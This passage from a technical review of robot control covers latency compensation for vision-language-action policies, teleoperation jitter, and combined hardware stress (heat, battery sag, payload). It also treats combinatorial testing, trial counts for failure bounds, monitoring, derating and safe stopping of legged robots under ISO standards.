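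Black and colleagues tested RTC on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They added 100 or 200 ms of latency, which raised the delay from about 6 steps to 11 or 16. RTC's throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time, did not fall. Synchronous execution slowed steadily, as expected, since waiting an extra 200 ms lengthens a cycle of about 590 ms by a third. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop triggered at both added delays.

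This is strong evidence for slow, position-controlled tasks, based on ten trials per task and setting. The experiments did not include legged robots, which cannot simply hold still, and injected only constant delays.

### Successors to real-time chunking

Later methods address different parts of the problem. Training-time RTC trains the model to continue from a given set of actions, so it adds no computation while the robot runs. VLASH calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts and gives the model that position instead of the current one. A2C2 leaves the slow model unchanged and adds a small network that uses the latest observation to correct each action.

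Agouzoul compared all of them with RTC on the simulated LIBERO tabletop tasks, using the small VLA SmolVLA and 400 trials per setting. At 50 control steps a second, a 20-step delay is 400 ms.

| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous execution without correction | about 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | about 75% | about 20% |
| Training-time RTC, trained on up to 8 steps | about 60% | about 25% |
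| VLASH, trained on up to 16 steps | about 57–61% | about 56% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% |

RTC did much worse here than on Black and colleagues' robot, which may be partly because Agouzoul used a different model and kept the original papers' settings without tuning them. RTC also led the uncorrected method by 14 points with no delay, so the methods must have differed in something besides their handling of delay. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) supports the overall finding, though, reporting large losses at high latency in LIBERO for RTC and for methods trained to continue the previous chunk, including the one in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026). It suggests that such training may tie the new actions too closely to the old path.

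The two methods that held up best benefited from being tested in simulation. VLASH received the robot's true future position from the recorded demonstrations, and that position would not be available on a real robot. A2C2's correcting network always received a current observation. Its 7 ms of computation would fit into a 20 ms control period, but a real camera and network connection would add delay.

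Training on stale observations also helps. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) separates a slow vision-language model, which takes 53 to 193 ms depending on its size, from a small network that produces the actions. This cuts the time from a new image to an action to 50 ms at every model size. Asynchronous execution alone did slightly worse than synchronous execution. Training the small network on observations as stale as those it would receive in use raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points, which put asynchronous execution ahead.

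*FlashVLA* (2026) reduces the delay itself by producing actions in a stream. In 50 simulated tasks with a one-step delay, it succeeded in 90.6% of trials, compared with 86.9% for VLASH and 86.0% for π0.5 with synchronous execution. A one-step delay is short, and running a model over a mobile network would cause far longer delays.

The length of an action chunk limits how much delay any method can bridge. If inference takes d steps, the robot must skip the first d actions of each new chunk and still have d left to execute while the next chunk is computed, so each chunk needs at least 2d actions. *DynamicVLA* (2026) tested this with chunks of 20 actions and a normal delay of about 6 steps. Performance stayed stable when the delay was increased by 4 steps, to 10. With longer delays, the robot had to wait between chunks and succeeded less often.

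The delays reported in these studies also leave out part of the total latency. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) counts only the time from taking an observation to having the chunk ready, not the sensor's own latency, and Black and colleagues make a similar simplification. There is therefore still some latency at the joint when these studies report a delay of zero steps.

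### Jitter on a teleoperated arm

In teleoperation, a person moves a leader robot and a follower robot copies it, often over a network. Deng and Yang (2026), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, studied teleoperation of a Franka arm. They fixed the delay between the controller's commands and the follower's response at 50 ms and drew the delay of the leader's messages at random. In simulation, they compared three controllers: a conventional one with PD feedback that acts on the delayed readings, an earlier learned method called PMDC that predicts the leader's state, and their own.

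| Total delay | PD on delayed readings | PMDC | Deng and Yang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–210 ms | 24.0 cm | 9.9 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 250–290 ms | 61.8 cm | 11.9 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 90–290 ms | 67.1 cm | 10.0 cm | 3.7 cm |

The figures are average distances between the two hands. The first and last rows have the same average delay, 190 ms, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of jitter. Jitter nearly tripled the PD controller's error but hardly affected the two controllers that predict. Deng and Yang write that PMDC degrades significantly under high variance, but their averages do not support that.

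Jitter hurts a PD controller mainly through its speed term. If a joint of the leader turns at 1 rad/s and the delay shrinks by 100 ms between one message and the next, the reported angle jumps by 0.1 radians. Over a 4 ms control step, the controller calculates this jump as a speed of 25 rad/s and produces a burst of torque unrelated to the leader's movement.

Deng and Yang's method avoids the jumps with a recurrent network that receives the leader's recent readings and their delays. Starting from the newest reading, the network predicts the leader's movement in 4 ms steps up to the present. The arm follows this smooth estimate, and a second learned policy adds small torque corrections.

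On a real Franka arm with delays of 90 to 290 ms, the same networks had an average error of 4.5 cm without retraining. The other two controllers were not run on hardware, so the methods can be compared only in simulation. The training and test movements were also smooth, repeating curves, which are easy to predict. If a person moving the leader at 0.5 m/s stopped suddenly, the follower could travel up to 14 cm further before the stop signal reached it.

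A common remedy for jitter is to hold every message until the longest expected delay has passed, which makes the delay constant. The table suggests that this would have helped little here. A constant 290 ms delay is at the top of the range in the middle row, where the PD controller did almost as badly as with jitter and both predicting controllers did worse than with jitter. Holding messages helps when the longest delay is still short compared with the robot's movements.

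### Which delays randomization absorbs

Randomizing latency in training works best for a delay that is constant but not exactly known, such as one that differs between two robots of the same model. The training range must include the true delay. The delay for commands to the table-tennis arm averaged 71 ms with a standard deviation of about 6 ms, so a range centred on half that average would almost never include it.

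Widening the range of training delays has a drawback, as widening the range of motor strengths does. In Agouzoul's tests on a simple simulated physics benchmark, training VLASH on delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 improved results at delays of 6 steps or more but lowered them by almost 10 percentage points at short delays. The choice of range barely affected training-time RTC there.

Randomizing latency during training often leaves out jitter. Abeyruwan and colleagues drew a latency for each component at the start of an episode and kept it fixed, and Malmir and colleagues did the same with a single delay. A policy trained this way is trained on many delays, but never on one that changes during an episode. To prepare it for jitter, the simulator has to redraw the delay within the episode. Black and colleagues, Agouzoul and *DynamicVLA* also left out jitter in their VLA tests, because they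 injected fixed delays.

Rare stalls are even harder to handle. If a computer freezes for 200 ms once an hour, a training run that draws delays from the usual range will hardly ever include such a freeze, and its effect on the average reward would be negligible. During the stall, the joint controller keeps pulling towards the last target. An arm at rest stays where it is, but for the balancing robot with a 0.3 m leg, the growing part of an error triples in that time. More varied training cannot recover information that has not arrived, so the options are to shorten the delay, run a fast balancing loop on a computer that does not stall, or move slowly enough that the robot can tolerate the delay.

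## Testing and monitoring a controller across hardware states

Most of the experiments described so far changed one hardware condition and held the rest steady. On a working robot, these conditions occur together. A payload increases the torque the leg motors must produce, which heats the motors and deepens the voltage sag, and a hot motor on a low battery has the least torque to spare. A controller that copes with each condition alone can still fail when they combine.

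### How three tolerable states produce a fall

Suppose a Go2 sets off on an inspection round with a 5 kg pack, and the round ends with a staircase.

1. The pack raises the torque in a supporting knee from 10 to 13.2 N·m, which increases the motor's heat by 74%.
2. Within about 20 minutes the motor is 60 °C hotter. Its magnets have lost 6% of their strength, so the joint controller must request 14 N·m to get 13.2. The knee rests 0.35 radians from its target instead of 0.25. Because hot copper also has more resistance, the motor now produces about 2.4 times as much heat as it did cool and unloaded.
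3. The larger currents drain the battery faster. By the time the robot reaches the stairs, the voltage drops to 85% of nominal whenever the legs push.
4. The robot still walks, only a little lower. Its joints move slowly enough for the drives to supply the requested current.
5. A foot catches the edge of a step, and a knee has to straighten quickly under load.
6. The knee can't produce enough torque at that speed, and the robot falls.

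The torque formula for a low battery also covers a hot motor. If k is the remaining fraction of magnet strength, ρ the factor by which resistance has risen and r the remaining fraction of voltage, the limit becomes

τ_max = τ_s (k / ρ)(r − k v / v₀)

Here k is 0.94 and ρ is 1.24. If catching the stumble without the pack takes 25% of stall torque at half the no-load speed, catching it with the pack takes 33%, because the pack raises the weight on the legs by about a third.

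| Motors and battery | Torque available, % of stall | No pack (needs 25%) | 5 kg pack (needs 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, full voltage | 50% | recovers | recovers |
| Hot, full voltage | 40% | recovers | recovers |
| Cool, 85% voltage | 35% | recovers | recovers |
| Hot, 85% voltage | 29% | recovers | falls |

In this example the robot keeps working under any two of the three conditions and fails only when all three occur together. The 25% is an assumption, and the calculation uses the same voltage with and without the pack, which overstates what the loaded robot can do.

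No experiment has traced this whole sequence on hardware, but Ongan and colleagues recorded part of it. During their humanoid's jump to the monkey bars, its smaller motors came close to their torque limits just as the battery sagged. Their simulator also models both heat and voltage. Each of the smaller motors has a counter I that fills under load and leaks away:

dI/dt = |τ| / τ_ref − I / 5

Time is in seconds and τ_ref is 40 N·m. At full load, the counter takes about 0.9 seconds to pass 0.8, the level at which training starts to penalise the arm motors. The policy trains with a sagging battery and learns to avoid heat, but the simulated motor weakens only through random torque limits that are unrelated to the counter.

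### Choosing which states to test

ISO's 2019 edition suggests that engineers run two searches in parallel. In one, they start from the known limits of each component and look for scenarios that would reach them. In the other, they start from operating conditions and foreseeable misuse and look for the limits those would expose.

For a Go2, the component limit might be the 86 °C shutdown temperature. Ségas and colleagues report that the robot reaches it after about two hours at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room under the manufacturer's own controller, even without a payload. An operating condition might be a delivery at the far end of a building, where a weak wireless signal delays commands and the battery is already half empty. Starting from both component limits and operating conditions is more likely to find combinations that don't appear in a data sheet or a route plan. Wan's thesis extends this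 with a structured vocabulary of scenarios and insufficiencies, from which software generates candidate triggering conditions.

Here are illustrative levels for a small quadruped:

| Condition | Normal | Strained | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | 30 °C | 60 °C | 80 °C |
| Battery | full | half charged | lowest charge allowed in service |
| Gearbox backlash | new | half the tolerance | full tolerance |
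| Joint calibration | correct | 1° offset | 2° offset |
| Payload | none | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |
| Added delay | none | 20 ms | 40 ms |

Six conditions at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A simulator can run them all in 178 batches, with 1,000 episodes per combination and 4,096 robots in parallel. Running them all on hardware is impractical, so engineers need a smaller set for physical tests.

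ISO's 2019 edition mentions combinatorial testing for this purpose. A pairwise design tests every level of each condition with every level of every other condition at least once. Six conditions with three levels each form 15 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 135 pairings to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, so at least nine tests are needed. Nine tests can cover every pairing for at most four conditions, but 12 are enough for all six, or 1.6% of the 729 possible combinations.

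A pairwise design may still miss the fall on the stairs, which happens only when three conditions combine. Any three conditions have 27 combinations of levels, and 12 tests can include at most 12 of them. Designs that cover every three-way combination need 33 tests. Engineers can run fewer by starting with the 12 pairwise tests and adding only the combinations they already suspect, such as a hot robot with a low battery and a heavy load.

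The most extreme level of a hardware variable isn't always the worst for the controller. A cold gearbox has more friction than a warm one, so the range of test temperatures should include a cold start. A calibration offset can be harmful in only one direction.

### Injecting a state in simulation

To simulate a hardware state, engineers have to change the part of the control chain where it acts. The RoboStress benchmark, from *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), does this for a simulated arm. It adds friction and gravity-compensation errors to the joint torques, and backlash and joint flexing to the joint positions. Earlier tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs) added random noise to the commanded hand movement. Unlike real errors, this noise doesn't depend on the arm's pose or recent motion.

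They ran π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks in seven altered states, with 800 episodes per state:

| Simulated state | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | nothing | 97.0% |
| Heavy payload | gravity error and flexing while the gripper holds an object | 44.1% |
| Thermal drift, friction | friction grows during the episode | 54.1% |
| Thermal drift, backlash | backlash grows during the episode | 83.4% |
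| Aged transmission | more friction and backlash in all joints | 33.2% |
| Aged joints | the same, plus more flexing | 29.5% |
| Aged shoulder | the same, in the three joints nearest the base | 43.9% |
| Aged elbow | the same, in one joint | 55.6% |

The drops are large, but their size depends on how severe the simulated state is, so the simulation needs checking against hardware. ISO's 2019 edition calls for an explanation of why an injected error represents the real phenomenon. Lee and colleagues provide one for the payload. They had a real arm repeat a recorded movement with 1 kg of weights in a bowl, then adjusted the model until the simulated hand strayed from its path by a similar amount. The adjusted model followed the real arm more closely than random noise did, but they judged the fit on the same recordings they had used to make it. Ségas and colleagues' thermal model was tested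 on runs not used for fitting, which is a harder test.

The RoboStress thermal scenario with growing friction looks doubtful. In the industrial arm discussed earlier, friction fell as the joints warmed up, so this scenario resembles a joint that is cooling down. RoboStress also does not combine a payload with wear or heat, and it leaves out battery voltage, calibration and latency.

Other tools cover some of these gaps. *Failing Gracefully* changes motor gains, joint constraints and sensor readings while the simulation runs. It lists battery degradation and voltage drop among the states to inject, but the software so far supports only motor shutdown, loose joints, noisy sensors, bias drift and gripper failure. *FaultGene* (2026) tests driving software on a hardware-in-the-loop setup, which feeds simulated sensor data through real computing hardware. It delays sensor timestamps by controlled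 amounts, treating a delay longer than the perception model can tolerate as a dropped frame, and shifts and rotates the sensor calibration in the same controlled way. Both injections would suit a robot.

Engineers need to be able to repeat a failure, whatever testing tool they use. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing the safety of robot policies by injecting faults, defines each test by its task and policy, the type of hazard, the injected change and its settings, and the random seeds. Without the settings and seeds, engineers can't tell whether a later version of the policy fixed the failure or passed by chance.

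### Repeating the selected cases on the robot

Calibration errors and delay are the easiest states to create, because software can offset the encoder readings or hold back messages, and undo either change instantly. A payload takes a minute to bolt on. Heat and charge take longer, and they are hard to set separately because walking until the motors are hot also drains the battery. To test a hot robot on a full battery, a technician has to heat the robot first and then swap in a charged battery.

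A hot robot also cools between trials. If a Go2 motor has a thermal time constant of 14 minutes and starts 60 °C above the air temperature, it cools by about 8 °C in a two-minute pause. The test log should therefore record the motor temperature at the start of each trial instead of just labeling the robot "hot".

Wear is the hardest state to reproduce. ISO's 2019 edition suggests accelerated ageing tests for actuators, as well as tests in cold and damp conditions and at different loads. A laboratory can run a gearbox on a bench until its backlash reaches the tolerance, then install it in the robot. It can also borrow the oldest robot in a fleet, but that robot will differ from a new one in more than its gears.

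Lee and colleagues compared a new arm with one that had a year of use, and π0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials on each. They had trained the policy separately on demonstrations from each arm, so the older arm's training data already reflected any wear. The equal success rates therefore don't show that a year's wear is harmless. Testing the effect of wear would require running the new arm's policy on the old arm.

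### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A controller that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 59 trials in a row, so 59 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight trials are not quite enough, because the chance can then be as high as 5.1%. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one trial fails, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 93 trials instead of 59.

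Bounding the failure rate at 5% for each of the 12 pairwise cases would take 12 × 59 = 708 trials, nearly as many as running all 729 combinations once. At ten minutes per trial, that is 118 hours. Running each of the 12 cases once, with no failures, only bounds their average failure rate at 22%. Pairwise designs are good for finding combinations that fail badly, but they can't show that a combination is safe.

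The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Fifty-nine climbs by one robot in one afternoon all use the same gearboxes and calibration in much the same weather. If a dangerous state occurs on 1% of trips, 59 randomly chosen trips have only a 45% chance of including it.

ISO's 2022 edition covers known scenarios, such as the cases in the test matrix, in clause 10 and unknown scenarios in clause 11. For unknown scenarios, the 2019 edition lists methods including long-term and fleet tests, randomized inputs and worst-case analysis, and calls for a justified test length. A robot maker could draw hardware states at random from fleet logs, but should then report how often rare states appeared.

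The 2019 edition also warns against averaging over a fleet, because a rare triggering event can still be unacceptable if one vehicle encounters it systematically. If one robot in a hundred has a loose knee and falls on every staircase, the failure rate is 1% across the fleet but 100% for the technician who works with that robot.

### When drifting hardware distorts a comparison of policies

Hardware state also affects research results. Suppose two equally good policies run on an arm whose success rate falls steadily from 80% to 60% as it warms up over a session. If policy A runs in the first half of the session and policy B in the second, A averages 75% and B 65%, a ten-point gap caused entirely by the arm.

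The drift in this example is plausible, since the SO-101 arm described earlier succeeded less often once its joints were hot. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning humanoid policies, warns that hardware wear can considerably change a task's difficulty, but doesn't measure the effect. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested policies on a set of low-cost arms, every policy except MolmoAct 2 ran with a misaligned front camera at one station and with another camera slightly blurry. Any lead that MolmoAct 2 has on the affected tasks could therefore come partly from the cameras. Some of the test objects also wore out.

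Drift can also be small. *AutoEval* (2025), a system in which robots test policies around the clock, repeated its evaluations after two months and found success rates within 6 percentage points of the earlier ones. This may be partly because the system limits joint torque and rests the arms for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool.

Evaluators reduce the problem mainly by interleaving trials of different policies. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of training methods for two-armed manipulation, researchers set up one starting arrangement and ran every policy on it in random order before moving to the next. The operator didn't know which policy was running. Lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all policies about equally.

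Mixed trials also allow a paired analysis, as in *Mulligan* (2026), which collects more training data from starting positions where a policy fails. On a marker-insertion task with 50 starting positions, a baseline succeeded 21 times and the policy trained with the new data succeeded 32 times. The reported p-value of 0.035 implies that the new policy succeeded at 17 positions where the baseline failed and failed at 6 where the baseline succeeded. Only those 23 positions are evidence of which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

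Scores from different sessions are harder to compare, because the hardware may have changed in between. *Mulligan* combined results from several rounds of training by counting only differences between policies tested in the same session. Over 300 pairs of marker-insertion trials, the new data raised the success rate from 34% to 46%.

When researchers mix trials of different policies on the same arm, a policy that works the motors hard heats the arm for whichever policy runs next, so a gentler policy loses part of its advantage. To learn how each policy behaves over a long shift, they need separate runs that start from the same temperature.

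### Watching the hardware state in service

No test programme covers every state, so a robot in service needs monitoring. Clause 13 of ISO's 2022 edition, which had no counterpart in the 2019 edition, covers the operation phase, including what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems.

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends that an operating record include the observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any intervention, and the verified outcome. For the hardware states discussed here, the useful measurements are motor temperatures, battery voltage and current, the gap between commanded and measured joint angles, and the age of each sensor reading when the policy uses it.

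Ségas and colleagues sampled these readings on the Go2 50 times a second but saved only summary statistics every two seconds. This keeps the log small, and the log still captures brief voltage dips if the statistics include the minimum. The Go2's reported motor temperature lags the actual temperature by about 12 seconds. During their loaded walk, the hottest motor warmed by about 3.4 °C per minute, so the lag made the reading less than 1 °C too low. The G1's motor drivers warmed by about 3 °C per second in the 100 m race. With the same lag, the reading would have been more than 35 °C too low, and a limiter that relied on it would have acted too late.

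A threshold on a single reading can raise too many false alarms. A monitor that checks the joint error 50 times a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, raises about 180 an hour. Averaging over several strides avoids most of them, and a short standing test before each trip is better still. In the running example, the knee should rest 0.25 radians from its target without a load. If it rests 0.30 radians away when the motors are cool and no payload has been declared, the likely causes are weak motors, friction or an undeclared payload, and a technician can investigate before the robot reaches the stairs.

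*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) warns, in its advice on radiation tests, that an unchanged success rate can hide repeated rescues by a supervisor. For thermal tests, it recommends recording temperature, power, latency and task behaviour together, because heat can slow the computer and so delay feedback.

Adaptive policies make monitoring harder. Lee and colleagues built one that uses the gap between commanded and executed movement to update the VLA while the robot works. It raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 76% on the new arm and 74% on the older one. But a policy that compensates for a loosening joint also hides the fault. *Physical AI* raises the same concern about retraining on every deviation, and says that a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration instead. A sensible compromise is to let the policy adapt, log the size of its corrections, and call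 a technician when they grow.

### Derating

When a reading approaches its limit, software can reduce what the robot attempts. The hot, loaded Go2 on a low battery had 29% of stall torque available at half the no-load speed and needed 33%. If the robot moves its knees at 40% of the no-load speed instead, the formula gives

0.94 / 1.24 × (0.85 − 0.94 × 0.40) ≈ 0.36

or 36% of stall torque, which is enough. Slower movement usually needs less torque as well, so the true gain is probably larger.

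Capping torque directly is riskier than limiting walking speed. According to Ségas and colleagues, engineers have mostly used torque caps on robots that are fixed in place or move slowly, where a cap doesn't endanger balance. A walking robot may need its full torque for a tenth of a second to recover from a stumble, and a cap would prevent that. Ségas and colleagues instead propose a governor that adjusts walking speed according to predicted motor temperatures, but they haven't built it yet. The speed limiter on the G1 in Beijing worked similarly but used measured temperatures.

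A derating rule should combine readings, because heat and low voltage both reduce the torque available. A rule that slows the robot only when a motor passes 80 °C or the battery falls below 20% would let it climb the stairs at full speed with its motors at 78 °C and its battery at 25%. Software could calculate the remaining torque from temperature and voltage and compare it with the torque the next part of the route needs. The policy also has to train at the reduced speeds.

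### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

For most machines, the last resort is to cut the power. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

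An arm with brakes on its joints can stop in any of these ways. A humanoid cannot stop safely by category 0, because it falls and gives a bystander little time to react. If its knees give way completely and its centre of mass starts 0.8 m up, it reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If its legs stay stiff and it starts one degree off balance, it takes a little over a second to lean 45 degrees.

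The practical alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot halts, lowers itself to the ground and then switches off. This takes several seconds and needs torque, charge and a working controller, so the temperature and voltage limits that trigger the stop must leave enough in reserve to complete it. Engineers should also test the stop in the hottest, lowest-charge and most heavily loaded states, because the robot will use it in those states. The release questions in ISO's 2019 edition include whether a function reaches a fallback condition without unreasonable risk, which for a humanoid means sitting or lying down in time.

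Some falls will still happen, and their consequences depend on where the robot is. *Failing Gracefully* multiplies the probability that a failed robot hits something by the severity of the collision, and adds the product to the penalty for each movement. A robot carrying hot water past a person would hold the bottle on the side away from the person. The method assumes that failures are inevitable, so it complements monitoring but cannot replace it.

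### What robot standards require

The road-vehicle standards don't apply to robots. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and ISO published new editions of both its parts in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers, and part 2 is for companies that install robots in a workplace. Both rely on a risk assessment and on safety functions such as emergency and protective stops. This approach suits an arm bolted to the floor, but it doesn't specify the battery levels, motor temperatures and delays at which to test a learned walking policy.

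ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including those on legs. Its working group was still drafting the standard in 2025. Until ISO publishes it, makers of balancing robots have to justify how their robots stop through a risk assessment. It makes sense for that assessment to cover the hardware states in which the robot can still sit down safely.
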